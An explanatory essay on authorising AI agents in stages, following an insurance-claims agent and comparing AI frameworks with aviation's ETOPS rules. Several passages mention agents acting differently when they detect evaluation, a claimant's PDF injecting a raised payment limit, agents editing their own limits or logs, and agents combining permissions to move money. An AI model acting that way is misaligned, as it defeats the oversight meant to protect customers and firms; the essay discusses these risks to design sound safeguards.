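# Authorising AI Agents for New Settings in Stages

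## What it means to authorise an AI agent in stages

Staged authorisation is the practice of giving an AI agent permission to act in a new setting one step at a time, with each step depending on evidence from that setting. The idea is older than AI. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine all have versions of it, and robotaxis have adopted it more recently. It matters for AI agents because firms now let software take actions that employees used to take, and an agent that has done well at one job is an obvious candidate for the next. Some financial firms already use agents at scale. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites the bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents on an internal platform, and the payments company Stripe, where more than 1,300 agent-written code changes are merged each week after human review. Should a good record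 at one job earn an agent authority at the next, or should the agent start again with less?

### From refunds to insurance claims

Suppose a firm has used an AI agent for a year to decide refund requests at its online shop. The agent looks up the order, checks whether the parcel came back, and sends the money or declines. Complaints are rare. The firm has started selling travel insurance and wants the same agent to decide the claims.

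Judging travel insurance claims differs from judging refunds, although in both jobs the agent compares evidence with a policy and decides whether to pay. A refund depends on a few facts already in the firm's own database, and a mistake costs at most the price of the goods. A claim may depend on a doctor's letter from Lisbon, a police report in Thai and an exclusion for illnesses the traveller already had. The sums can run to tens of thousands of euros, and a wrong refusal can leave a family with a hospital bill. People who falsely report a stolen camera also use different tricks from people who return worn shoes. Hsu and colleagues list insurance claims separately among 52 candidate uses of agents in finance, and under their scheme a move into a new domain ordinarily voids the agent's earlier assurance.

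### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools as well as producing text. The firm's refund system is an agent because it opens the order and sends the money back, whereas a chatbot that only explains the refund policy is not. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no agreed definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes an agent as a model with a goal, tools such as a web browser or a memory, and the code that joins them, called scaffolding. An agent therefore includes more than its model, and Hsu and colleagues attach their claims about reliability to a whole deployment, meaning the model version, tools, credentials, environment and accountable owner at a given time. By that standard, the firm has a different deployment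 as soon as it connects its refund agent to the claims system, even if the model is the same.

Most such agents are learned systems, meaning their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. For example, nobody at the firm wrote a rule for reading a blurred receipt, so nobody can learn from the code what the agent will do with one.

Capability is what an agent is able to do. The firm's agent may be able to read a policy document and work out whether it covers a broken ankle. Authorisation is a decision, by someone entitled to make it, that an agent may take stated actions in a stated setting. For example, the head of claims signs a document that lets the agent pay for delayed baggage. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil, point out that companies already treat people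 this way, since an employee who can do a task alone may still need a signature first. In their scheme, capability only sets an upper limit on an agent's freedom, so a very capable system may get less freedom than a weaker one with a tight scope.

A good test result is therefore not enough to authorise an agent. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in organisations, requires demonstrated technical support; permission under law, contract and internal policy; and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. None of these implies the others. The agent could pass every test the firm sets and still have no authority to pay, because the insurance contract guarantees customers a human decision.

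The operating domain is the range of tasks, users, data, tools and conditions for which someone has assessed the agent, together with how often each occurs. For the refund agent, it is one shop's customers, one returns policy and one order database. The term comes from automated driving, where a system's "operational design domain" is the set of conditions in which it should work, such as the type of road and the time of day. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) applies the term to AI systems in general. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes using it in risk assessments of general-purpose models, where auditors have so far made little use of it.

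An agent's domain includes how often each kind of case comes up, because a change in the mix can change its error rate. Suppose the claims agent gets 1% of baggage claims and 10% of medical claims wrong. If 5% of claims are medical and the rest are for baggage, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.45%. If the firm then starts selling policies to retired people on cruises and the medical share rises to 40%, the error rate rises to 4.6%, even though the agent and the two kinds of claim are the same.

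### Autonomy and domain

An agent's autonomy level is how far it acts without a person's involvement. The refund agent's level is high because nobody looks at a refund before the money goes out. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which adapts papers from the OECD, places a system that suggests an action and proceeds only if a person approves at the low end, and a system that acts entirely on its own at the high end. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy in five levels by the role left to the user, and argues that autonomy is a design choice. A developer can use the same model, tools and environment to build an agent with low or high autonomy.

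Staging can widen what an agent may do alone (its autonomy) or where it may do it (its domain). People shouldn't conflate the two, because an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a card-fraud system that approves or declines a payment within milliseconds, with no person involved until afterwards. Its autonomy is about as high as possible, but its domain is tiny because it does one task under pre-set rules. IMDA describes the reverse case, a software agent that can browse the web and read and change files. It handles a huge variety of material but has almost no autonomy, because it needs human approval at each step or must follow a fixed procedure.

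Neither scale measures risk. Judging by the type of action alone, Hsu and colleagues rate a fully autonomous agent that can only read data as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for someone to approve with one click.

The refund agent has a lot of autonomy in a narrow domain. Expanding it in stages would mean adding insurance claims to its domain but giving it less autonomy over them, while still letting it pay refunds alone. The quicker way would be to give it the same autonomy over claims as it has over refunds, so that it pays claims alone from the first day.

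The firm can also expand the domain in stages, starting with delayed baggage and leaving medical claims until last. IMDA describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did something similar with coding agents. From October 2025, GovTech gave the agents only to its own staff, for use on lower-risk systems, and did not let them connect to outside tools through the protocol agents commonly use to do so. The second phase extends them to developers in other agencies and then to outside contractors. It also lets users choose a sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which the agent can run some commands without asking each time. Expanding autonomy and domain in the same phase is convenient, but if errors increase afterwards, it is harder to tell which change caused them.

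### Stages, gates and checks

A stage is a period in which an agent works under fixed limits on its actions, scale and autonomy. The firm might plan three stages for the insurance claims.

In the drafting stage, the agent reads each claim and writes a proposed decision with reasons. An adjuster, the employee who decides claims, makes the actual decision and issues the payment. Hsu and colleagues grade actions by how hard they are to undo, and a draft is fully reversible.

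In the approval stage, the agent prepares the payment and the money goes out once an adjuster approves it. An adjuster who has approved 300 correct payments in a row may well stop reading them, and moving funds is irreversible on the same grading. To account for this, Hsu and colleagues classify agents by their approval logs rather than their settings. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as one tier more autonomous than its configuration suggests.

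In the limited-payment stage, the agent can pay claims of up to, say, €200 on its own. It sends larger claims to an adjuster. It also sends every refusal to an adjuster, because a cap on payments doesn't protect a traveller whose valid claim the agent turns down.

*CAGE-1* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating agents in companies, has a "supervised" level, at which the agent prepares actions for approval, and a "controlled" level, at which it carries out limited actions within set boundaries. It recommends that most companies start no higher than the supervised level.

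A gate is the decision to move an agent from one stage to the next, together with the evidence required and the person or body that decides. For example, the head of claims might let the agent leave the drafting stage if adjusters overturned fewer than 20 of its last 1,000 drafts and none of the overturned drafts wrongly refused a medical claim. A check is an observation of the agent's behaviour that counts as evidence at a gate. For instance, a senior adjuster could decide 50 claims without seeing the agent's drafts, then count how many of the drafts differ from those decisions.

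Staged authorisation can reduce an agent's autonomy as well as extend it. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gains autonomy skill by skill, and each promotion requires evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded human authorisation. If quality drops, the system withdraws autonomy for that skill without human approval. *Soei* (2026) proposes much the same for coding agents, by class of task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing agents, matched to their autonomy, the sensitivity of the domain and the scope of what they can do.

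### The argument for staging

The argument that the firm should authorise the agent in stages, rather than simply switch it on, has six premises, all of which are necessary.

1. Success in one setting is weak evidence for another. The firm's year of refunds is a clean record, a count of cases handled without an observed harmful failure. How much such a record proves even about refunds is a matter of calculation, and using it to support a claim about insurance is a further step, called evidence transfer. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates evidence that is valid from evidence that applies. Take an agent that trades shares, which its owner has tested under stated assumptions about volatility and liquidity. The market then breaks down. The old test results are as accurate as ever and the agent has not changed, but the results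 no longer justify letting it trade alone. The refund record could be like that, accurate and beside the point.

2. A limited stage keeps harm small while evidence gathers. A bad draft costs some of an adjuster's time. With a limit of €200 and 50 claims a day, the agent cannot pay out more than €10,000 in a day, however badly it goes wrong. IMDA recommends gradual rollout for this reason, and suggests limiting the users, the tools and the systems at the start.

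3. Behaviour within a stage predicts behaviour after it. The firm watches the agent under supervision in order to learn how it will act without supervision. An engine on a test stand has no means of telling the test from a flight, whereas a learned system may recognise that it is probably in a test (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and may act differently once it is out of one. Hsu and colleagues list among their open questions how to keep benchmarks trustworthy when agents can do this.

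4. Harmful failures are noticed and recorded. A gate that counts failures is only as good as the count. An engine that fails in flight loses thrust in front of a crew, whereas a learned system that wrongly refuses a claim can produce a fluent and plausible letter of refusal, which looks in the file just like a correct one.

5. The system stays the same between gates. If it doesn't, the evidence from the last gate describes something that the firm no longer runs. An engine in service keeps its approved design until someone applies to change it, whereas an agent can change overnight through a vendor's model update, a new tool or the contents of its own memory. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, separates "learned" AI, which is static in use, from "learning" AI, which goes on adapting, and wants a different method of assurance for each. Learning systems may adapt in ways that weaken their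 original safety profile, as the regulator warns in a passage quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. A static model does not settle the matter for an agent, because the tools and credentials around the model can change too. Feng and colleagues would make a developer renew an agent's certificate after a change to its technical specification or its environment.

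6. Waiting costs less than the harm it avoids. While the agent drafts, the firm pays adjusters to do work that the agent might do as well, and a traveller who could have had the money in a minute waits a week for it. If the agent is in fact more accurate than the adjusters, the delay causes mistakes as well as expense. Against that the firm has to set the wrong payments and wrong refusals that an unstaged launch would have produced, and on the day it decides, it knows neither figure.

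## How the schemes for AI agents work

A firm that accepts the argument for staging still has to decide what the stages are, what evidence is needed to move from one to the next, and what happens when that evidence goes out of date. Four recent designs address these questions, some in much more detail than others. None of them comes with results from a real agent whose authority it governed, so they are still proposals.

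### Levels named after the user

For the firm's insurance claims, the five autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues would look roughly like this.

| Level | User's role | How the claims agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The adjuster runs the claim and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as summarising a hospital letter. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The adjuster and the agent divide the work, and the adjuster can edit the agent's part or take it over at any time. |
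| 3 | Consultant | The agent works through the claim and asks for advice. The adjuster can request changes but may have no way to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the adjuster only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides and pays. The adjuster can read the log and press an off switch. |

The approval stage in the firm's plan is level 4, second from the top, which may surprise a manager who thinks of a human click as tight control. Feng and colleagues illustrate why with agents that earn money. An agent that needs only a single click of approval to do so carries similar risks to one that can do it alone, even though the second looks more dangerous.

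Under one proposal, a third party would issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, given its tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, a similar argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The certifier would then run its own private tests. The certifier could be a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company.

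Renewing a certificate requires repeating the same procedure, though a minor change may get a quicker review. If the firm gives its claims agent a tool that can edit customer records, there will be new situations in which the agent should ask for approval, and the old tests won't have covered them.

Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The tester picks a pass mark and first runs the agent with no help. If it passes, it counts as level 5. If it fails, the tester repeats the tasks while giving approvals, then advice, then hands-on help, until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

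This test mixes up autonomy and ability, although the essay's central claim is that they are separate. An agent that pays without asking but handles the medical claims badly would need a lot of help to pass, so it could come out at level 2 even though nothing in its design stops it from paying alone.

A certificate also doesn't show whether the agent decides claims well. An agent with a level 4 certificate should ask before it pays, but it may ask about the wrong payment. The scheme has no rule for earning a higher level, since a developer who wants one writes a new case. The essay presents the evaluation as an early idea and reports no trial of it or of the certificates.

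### A rule for promotion and demotion

*The Digital Apprentice*, from the company Pheo, gives a rule for moving each of an agent's skills up through four tiers. A skill starts in the observation tier, where the agent watches people work and produces nothing. After a set number of sessions, a person can move the skill to the sandbox tier, where the agent writes drafts and a supervisor reviews every one. The third is the draft tier, where a person approves each output before it has any outside effect, and the last is the autonomous tier.

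Promotion out of the sandbox and draft tiers depends mainly on the correction rate. Take a window W of N consecutive outputs for one skill. The correction rate ρ(W) is the number of outputs that a person had to correct, divided by N. The agent moves up only if all of these hold:

- The rate has fallen: ρ in the current window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The rate is low: ρ in the current window is at or below a fixed threshold.
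- If the firm has a validated way to score quality, a required share of the outputs in the window score above a set mark.
- A person has recorded a decision to promote.

Suppose the firm uses windows of 200 baggage claims and a threshold of 5%. Adjusters correct 24 drafts in the first window, then 19, 13 and 8 in the next three. The correction rate has fallen from 12% to 4%, so it is both lower than three windows ago and under the threshold. If the quality scores are also good enough, the head of claims may promote the agent but doesn't have to.

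The system moves a skill down without a person's sign-off when the correction rate rises above a separate threshold, or when a measure of how unfamiliar the incoming cases are exceeds its limit. Before the skill can move back up, the agent must meet the promotion conditions again and a person must record a new decision.

Under this rule, an agent with no corrections in either window fails the first condition, because zero is not lower than zero. A consistently excellent agent might therefore never advance, while a mediocre one that improves does. A firm could fix this problem by dropping the condition once the correction rate is low enough. The paper gives no values for the window size or thresholds, so the firm would also have to choose those.

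A harder problem is that corrections depend on reviewers, who may stop reading the agent's work, a failure that supervised trials have studied. The paper recommends planting test errors to find out whether reviewers are still reading. The problem is worse in the autonomous tier, where people step in only for exceptions. Corrections may become rare there simply because nobody is checking, and one of the two demotion triggers is then weakest where the agent has the most authority. The scheme still has automated monitoring in that tier, but the firm has to trust that the monitoring works.

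The pilot tested whether certain techniques improve an AI model's answers; it did not test anything described above. A model from the Qwen family answered 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, and a model from the Gemma family graded the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as whether the advice was practical. The average score was 0.717 with plain retrieval from a collection of professional documents. Generating several answers and picking the best raised it to 0.780. The average reached 0.957 after the system had turned the documents into explicit guidance on method and style.

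When the prompts then moved to a new topic, the average fell to 0.930, and the score for practical next steps was only 0.770. Switching to a technique that merges differing answers brought the average back up to 0.957.

The samples are small, the results have no confidence intervals or significance tests, and the grades predate any human check of the answers. The same model graded the answers and ranked the candidates, so some of the gain from picking the best may come from its grades matching its own rankings rather than from better answers. The results also concern only the quality of answers, as the pilot did not promote or demote any agents.

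### Authority that follows conditions

Shajari focuses less on tiers than on whether the reasons for an agent's current authority still hold. First, the person or organisation the agent acts for sets a ceiling on its authority. Under that ceiling, evidence that is both valid and applicable supports claims, such as "this agent can trade safely on its own". A written policy then turns the supported claims into limits on what the agent may do. When a condition changes, the software works through the chain from evidence to limits again.

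The trading test used a prototype built on an open-source trading project, with a ceiling of $30,000 per order. With all the evidence in place, the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. The test then changed only the variable that described the market, from "normal" to a state that the earlier evaluation had not covered. Because that evaluation no longer applied, the policy lowered the order limit to $1,000 and withdrew permission to trade live, even though the agent itself had not changed. The agent could then only propose simulated orders for a person to approve. When the variable returned to "normal", the policy restored the agent's earlier authority.

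Another test applied two policies to the same facts. After the market changed, the cautious policy removed live trading and set the limit at $1,000, while the tolerant one kept live trading and set the limit at $5,000. The difference is realistic, since firms accept different levels of risk, but it means the scheme doesn't determine how much authority a given amount of evidence deserves. Somebody has to write that into the policy, and it is the hardest part of the decision.

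The tests show only that the software follows its own rules. They ran against a simulated broker, and the test set the market variable, whereas in real trading the difficulty is noticing in time that the market has changed. Shajari also says that the experiments cover authority that shrinks and recovers, but not an agent that starts with little authority and earns more, which is the case the insurance firm cares about.

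Only a written rule covers that case. Any change that permits even one action the old limits ruled out must meet the policy's conditions for promotion, even if the change tightens other limits. For example, if the firm lowered the payment cap from €200 to €150 but let the agent refuse claims on its own, someone could present the change as a reduction. Under Shajari's rule it is a promotion, because the agent could not refuse claims on its own before.

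Evidence from a sandbox gets only partial credit because simulated trading can show that an agent obeys its limits, but can't fully show how it copes with partly filled orders, a provider failure or an irreversible loss. Similarly, if the firm tests its agent on last year's claims, it can see how the agent reads documents, but not what fraudsters will try once they learn that small claims are paid without human review.

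Shajari concedes a further gap: the scheme's mathematics has no term for evaluation awareness, which can make even valid and applicable evidence misleading.

### A separate profile for each use

The scheme from Hsu and colleagues, sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, uses documents called Agent Reliability Profiles. Each Profile is a claim that one particular deployment works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated domain, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. The draft standardises five autonomy tiers, 12 classes of action and 55 named controls. It leaves the list of domains open, with 52 uses in finance as a first attempt at filling it.

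Some entries are narrow. Alerts about possible money laundering, for example, are split between two. One covers money that moves unusually fast and "structuring", the splitting of a large sum into small deposits to avoid attention. The other covers trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion and shell companies. An agent with a Profile for the first kind of alert has no assurance for the second, even if the same team of analysts handles both.

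The list has only two entries for insurance, one for underwriting and one for deciding claims, so it would not by itself separate claims for lost suitcases from claims for hospital bills. Other details have to separate them, because each use also varies with the customers, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences of failure and the jurisdiction. A large bank with 52 uses, three groups of customers and four jurisdictions could in principle need 624 Profiles, one for each combination.

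To keep this affordable, Hsu and colleagues allow three levels of assurance. For an "asserted" Profile, the firm compiles its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent. For a "validated" one, the firm tests the agent in its own environment. For a "verified" one, an independent assessor runs those tests. A Profile can have stronger evidence for some parts of its claim than for others, but the weakest part sets its headline level. Good evidence about the controls therefore can't raise that level if nobody has tested the domain.

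Some failures block a Profile however good the average. Inventing a fact is one such failure for an agent that drafts reports on suspicious transactions. In the draft's worked examples, a Profile lasts a month, or less if the model, the tools or the controls change materially before then.

All of this is still a working draft, and no Profiles exist yet for real deployments. The first planned step is to find out whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. The research questions include whether the measures in a Profile predict real incidents, which is what a firm would most want to know before relying on one. Since nothing has been tested, an asserted Profile in particular could look more reassuring than it should.

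### Should permission attach to the model or the deployment?

Hsu and colleagues attach the Profile to a deployment because that is where the risk arises. A sandboxed product that can only read data poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, likewise ties each authorisation to one agent system and one workflow. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that safety is not a property of models.

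Reviewing each deployment separately can miss a fault they all share. The World Economic Forum's playbook warns that many of a firm's agents may run on the same model, so one weakness can spread to all of them at once. A hundred teams could each review their own agent, find nothing unusual and never learn that the same trick works on all of them.

At a bank where 20,000 employees are building agents, nobody is going to write a careful assessment of each one. Hsu and colleagues propose a compromise. The bank assesses the platform once, to establish what no agent built on it can do, and each agent's Profile refers to that assessment. If anyone finds a way past the platform's limits, every Profile that relies on them becomes void.

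AI developers' safety frameworks, as Feng and colleagues described them in 2025, set thresholds by what a model can do, such as carrying out AI research alone. Developers focus on the model partly because they have to decide whether to release it before they know who will deploy it or for what. Also, if a model can help people break into computer networks, an honest insurance firm's careful settings don't stop others from using it that way.

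The case for assessing the deployment rather than the model alone is much stronger, though, when deciding whether an agent may pay medical claims, because no test of the model alone will include the firm's policy wording, customers or payment system. Model tests can still rule out a model before the firm spends time on it, and a newly discovered fault in a model should prompt a review of every permission that depends on that model.

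### Fixed gates or continuous review?

With fixed gates, the head of claims reviews the evidence and makes a decision that stands until the next gate. This gives a named person to hold responsible and a record that an outsider can read. The weakness is that conditions can change between gates. Hsu and colleagues admit that a Profile describes one moment while agents keep drifting. If a Profile is valid for a month and a large airline goes bankrupt on the second day, the agent would spend the next four weeks handling a flood of claims unlike any it has seen, and its Profile would still be valid.

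Continuous review is meant to catch this. Shajari argues that a permission fixed in advance suits autonomous agents badly, because their circumstances can change while they act. Recalculating an agent's authority took under four microseconds in a local benchmark that left out networks, databases and the model itself. Detecting that something has changed is harder. If no monitor reports the airline's collapse, the software has nothing to recalculate and the agent keeps its old authority, just as it would under fixed gates.

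The schemes also differ on whether a person must approve the return of lost authority. In Shajari's trading test, authority returned automatically when the market recovered. *The Digital Apprentice* requires a new human decision. Which is better depends on why the agent lost authority. If conditions changed and then changed back, the old evidence applies again and there may be little for a person to decide. If the agent was making mistakes, the old evidence made it look better than it was, and someone should look at what went wrong before restoring any authority.

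It is sensible to reduce an agent's authority automatically and expand it only at gates. *The Digital Apprentice* works this way, and Shajari also suggests that demotion may need to be faster than promotion. However, when the airline collapses, the agent loses its authority and all the claims go to the adjusters in the same week that the number of claims multiplies. If the firm has cut its staff because the agent was doing so well, it won't have enough people to handle them. Automatic demotion is safe only for a firm that keeps enough people to do the work, which reduces the savings it hoped to get from the agent.

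### Why the limits have to sit outside the model

The firm could write "never pay more than €200" in the agent's instructions, and the agent would probably comply most of the time. But instructions only influence a learned system's behaviour, and other text can influence it too. A claims agent reads documents from claimants, who have a financial motive to manipulate it. One of them could hide the line "the limit is now €5,000" in a PDF.

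Similarly, Shajari points out that an agent told to act as a research analyst may still be able to write a valid trading order, and that its assigned role won't prevent it from sending the order if it has the tools and credentials to do so. A separate system that the agent has to go through should therefore enforce the limit. In the firm's case, the payment service would hold the bank credentials, check each request against the agent's current limits and reject anything over €200, even if the PDF had fooled the model.

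That service should also reject any kind of action nobody has expressly allowed. In Shajari's tests, the software let through an order for a permitted share. It blocked an order for options, which were outside the agent's scope, and a trade in a structured derivative, which was not on the list of permitted actions.

An agent needs more than one check, because some of the relevant facts only become available later. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care robot that has to visit three rooms. Before the robot sets off, software can check that the plan matches the carer's request and the home's rules. The software needs current information about the building to learn that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and it can check that the movement itself is safe only while the robot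 is moving. The second of these three checks determines whether the robot is still inside its operating domain and how much autonomy it should have there.

The checks on a claims agent follow a similar sequence. The firm can check in advance that the agent is allowed to handle baggage claims. It learns that the item is a €9,000 cello only when it opens the claim, and it can't confirm that the limit is still in force until the moment of payment.

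Bensalem and colleagues also show how to combine the checks. If each of three layers works with a probability of at least 0.99, then all three work together with a probability of at least 1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 0.97, even if their failures are related. At the firm's 50 claims a day, that allows an average of up to 1.5 claims a day on which some layer fails. Getting a trustworthy figure for each layer is harder than combining the probabilities, because the steps in an agent's log depend on one another and ordinary methods for independent samples don't work. Bensalem and colleagues list this as an open problem. Their position paper argues for the architecture and sketches it.

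They cite tests on a benchmark called AgentSafetyBench, where none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents did much worse on safe behaviour (30.4%) than on safe content (68.4%). Newer agents may well do better, but the argument about timing would still hold, because even a better model can't check a fact that doesn't exist yet.

Another gap arises when an agent's limit drops after the software has approved an order but while the order is still in a queue. A system that records only the approval will still send the order. Shajari's solution is to number each version of the agent's authority and stamp that number on every approval. If an order carries number 41 and the current version is 42, the gateway rejects it. In the test of this mechanism, the simulated broker received no calls from the outdated approval.

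This protects only what the firm controls. The limit can still change in the short interval between the firm's last check and the bank's acceptance of a payment. Closing that interval requires the bank's cooperation or a design that makes the check and the payment a single step. A change in the agent's authority can't stop a payment that the bank has already irrevocably accepted.

The arrangement also assumes that the agent can't change or bypass the controls. An agent that can edit its own limits, alter the log or find another route to the bank has no effective limits. Shajari assumes this separation without testing it, and agents have already reached systems outside their authority. Groups of agents pose a further risk, as Hsu and colleagues point out. One agent can look up an account, another can prepare a transfer and a third can submit it. Each stays within its own permissions, but together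 they move money, which none of them could do alone.

Even perfectly enforced limits cover only what software can check. A payment service can verify an amount, a recipient and a type of action, but it can't detect that the agent has misread a doctor's letter and turned down a valid claim for €180. Hard limits cap the damage during a stage but provide little evidence of whether the agent is ready for the next one.

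### What authorities require and what they advise

Most official material on authorising agents is advice. For example, the framework from Singapore's IMDA recommends a gradual rollout. *The Digital Apprentice* criticises such frameworks for staying at a high level, and the criticism is fair, since advice to start small doesn't tell a head of claims when to expand the rollout.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, is more specific about enforcement. In July 2026 it published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* with industry partners. Hsu and colleagues describe it as a reference model in which software checks an agent's identity, its delegated authority, the institution's controls and the risk thresholds before each action, and keeps a log that reveals tampering. This is close to the outside enforcement that Shajari wants, but a reference model is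 guidance for firms and does not in itself impose a legal duty.

The World Economic Forum's non-binding playbook recommends a written authorisation for each deployment, called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The profile records what the agent is for, what it may do, the controls and evidence required, who is accountable and how often the permission comes up for renewal. The work goes through three phases (design and assessment, preparation and deployment, then monitoring and improvement), and the firm has to set in advance the minimum requirements for moving from one to the next. Named people must be responsible for particular decisions, including expanding the agent's authority and accepting the risk.

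The playbook advises firms to begin where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and where there are agreed examples of good work to compare against. Delayed baggage claims fit that description much better than medical claims. The playbook also covers agents that employees build for themselves, which can spread through a company before anyone has authorised them. Such an agent should enter the formal process once it connects to company systems, works across teams or does anything with serious consequences.

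In the United States, by contrast, the federal banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on managing model risk, SR 26-2, leaves out generative and agentic AI and refers banks to their broader risk management. Mike Hsu, the lead author of the Profile draft, is a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main American bank supervisors. He and his colleagues say the change gives banks more flexibility but leaves it unclear what supervisors expect.

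The clearest binding instrument in their survey is the European Union's AI Act. It classifies uses of AI by risk, and its duties for high-risk systems include a formal assessment, logging and human oversight. They point out that it has no scale of autonomy. A firm could argue that it meets the oversight requirement by having an adjuster click "approve" 300 times a day. They also find that certification under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's management system but not how any particular agent behaves.

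So a European insurer could have legal duties about oversight and records, depending on how the Act classifies its system, but none of the instruments above legally requires it to expand an agent's authority in steps. More specific standards may follow. Shajari cites a 2026 concept paper from NIST, the American standards institute, which treats the identity and authorisation of agents as an emerging problem for standards. Hsu and colleagues expect that if an agent causes serious harm at a regulated institution before a shared framework exists, regulators will respond with crude rules that also hold back useful agents.

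## Staged permission in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear regulators have granted permission in steps for decades, so their schemes, unlike those for AI agents, have governed real machines. The best documented scheme covers twin-engine airliners. If one engine fails over the Atlantic, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the remaining engine, so regulators had to decide how far from an airport these aircraft may fly.

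### From 60 minutes to 330

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the limit on how far an aircraft may fly from an airport to 1936, when the operator of an aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along the route. A 1953 rule kept aircraft with two or three engines within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, and in 1964 the regulator exempted those with three. The 60 minutes are flying time on one engine in still air.

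The FAA then let twin-engine aircraft fly further in steps, allowing 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. These flights became known as ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operation with two-engine airplanes. A 2007 rule made it possible to go beyond 180 minutes, and four years later Boeing offered up to 330 minutes on its 777. AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011) notes that an airline buying the option had to fly 240-minute routes for a year first.

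According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the rate of engine shutdowns fell to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA gives its own requirements much of the credit. That's plausible, but engines were already improving, which is why airlines had asked for longer limits, and no comparable fleet flew long routes without the rules.

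### What each step requires

The main measure is the in-flight shutdown rate, the number of times an engine stops in the air per 1,000 hours of engine operation. The rates below come from the FAA's current certification standard, *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, and the experience requirements come from the agency's 2008 guidance.

| Diversion time | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience the airline normally needs |
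|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | No fixed figure | Little or none |
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 (one per 20,000 hours) | 12 months with this aircraft and engine |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 (one per 50,000 hours) | 12 months of 120-minute flights |
| Up to 240 minutes | 0.01 (one per 100,000 hours) | Existing approval for 180 minutes |
| Beyond 240 minutes | 0.01 (one per 100,000 hours) | 24 months at 180 minutes or more, including 12 at 240 |

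The rate is averaged over the past 12 months across the world fleet of aircraft with that combination of airframe and engine. Under the ordinary route to approval, this fleet must first accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours. A manufacturer that meets only the 0.05 rate must also list fixes that would lower the rate to 0.02.

These thresholds allow some failures. At 0.05 per 1,000 hours, a fleet could have 12 engine shutdowns in 250,000 hours and still qualify for 120 minutes. An aircraft normally survives losing one engine, so regulators can learn from failures that hurt nobody. Crashes alone would have given them almost no data. A draft that an adjuster overturns could serve the same purpose for the insurance firm, since it exposes an error before a customer is harmed.

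A longer diversion requires a lower engine failure rate because the second engine must run for longer. At 0.05 failures per 1,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a two-hour diversion is about 2 × 0.00005, or 1 in 10,000. A three-hour diversion would raise that chance to 1.5 in 10,000 at the same rate, but to 0.6 in 10,000 at the stricter rate of 0.02.

This calculation assumes that the engines fail independently. The true risk is much higher if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both engines, so airlines need special procedures for doing the same work on both. Similarly, a second agent that checks the first one's claims can make the same mistakes if both run on the same model.

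The shutdown rate is also incomplete because it leaves out engines that restart automatically straight after stopping and engines that produce too little thrust but that the crew leaves running. Many diversions have causes unrelated to the engines, such as a sick passenger or a loss of cabin pressure, so the FAA also requires airlines to plan for diversions. They need a suitable airport with good enough weather, enough fuel to reach it, and a system that can suppress a cargo fire for the whole flight there plus 15 minutes. The claims agent's closest equivalent to a diversion airport is an adjuster who has time to take over.

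### Two approvals

An airline needs its own approval to fly ETOPS, even with an aircraft already approved for it. The manufacturer first obtains approval for the combination of airframe and engine, and the aircraft's flight manual must state that this finding "does not constitute operational approval to conduct ETOPS". Each airline then has to show that it can maintain the aircraft, plan the routes and train its crews, mechanics and dispatchers, and must complete at least one validation flight.

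Aviation regulators assess the equivalents of both an AI agent's model and its deployment, and a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other.

The year of experience in the table is only one way for an airline to demonstrate competence. Under the "accelerated" method, it can instead prove each of its procedures, sometimes on a different type of aircraft. The airline and the FAA agree a series of "review gates", which normally start six months before the first ETOPS flight and continue for at least six months after it. By 2008, most new approvals since the method's introduction had used it.

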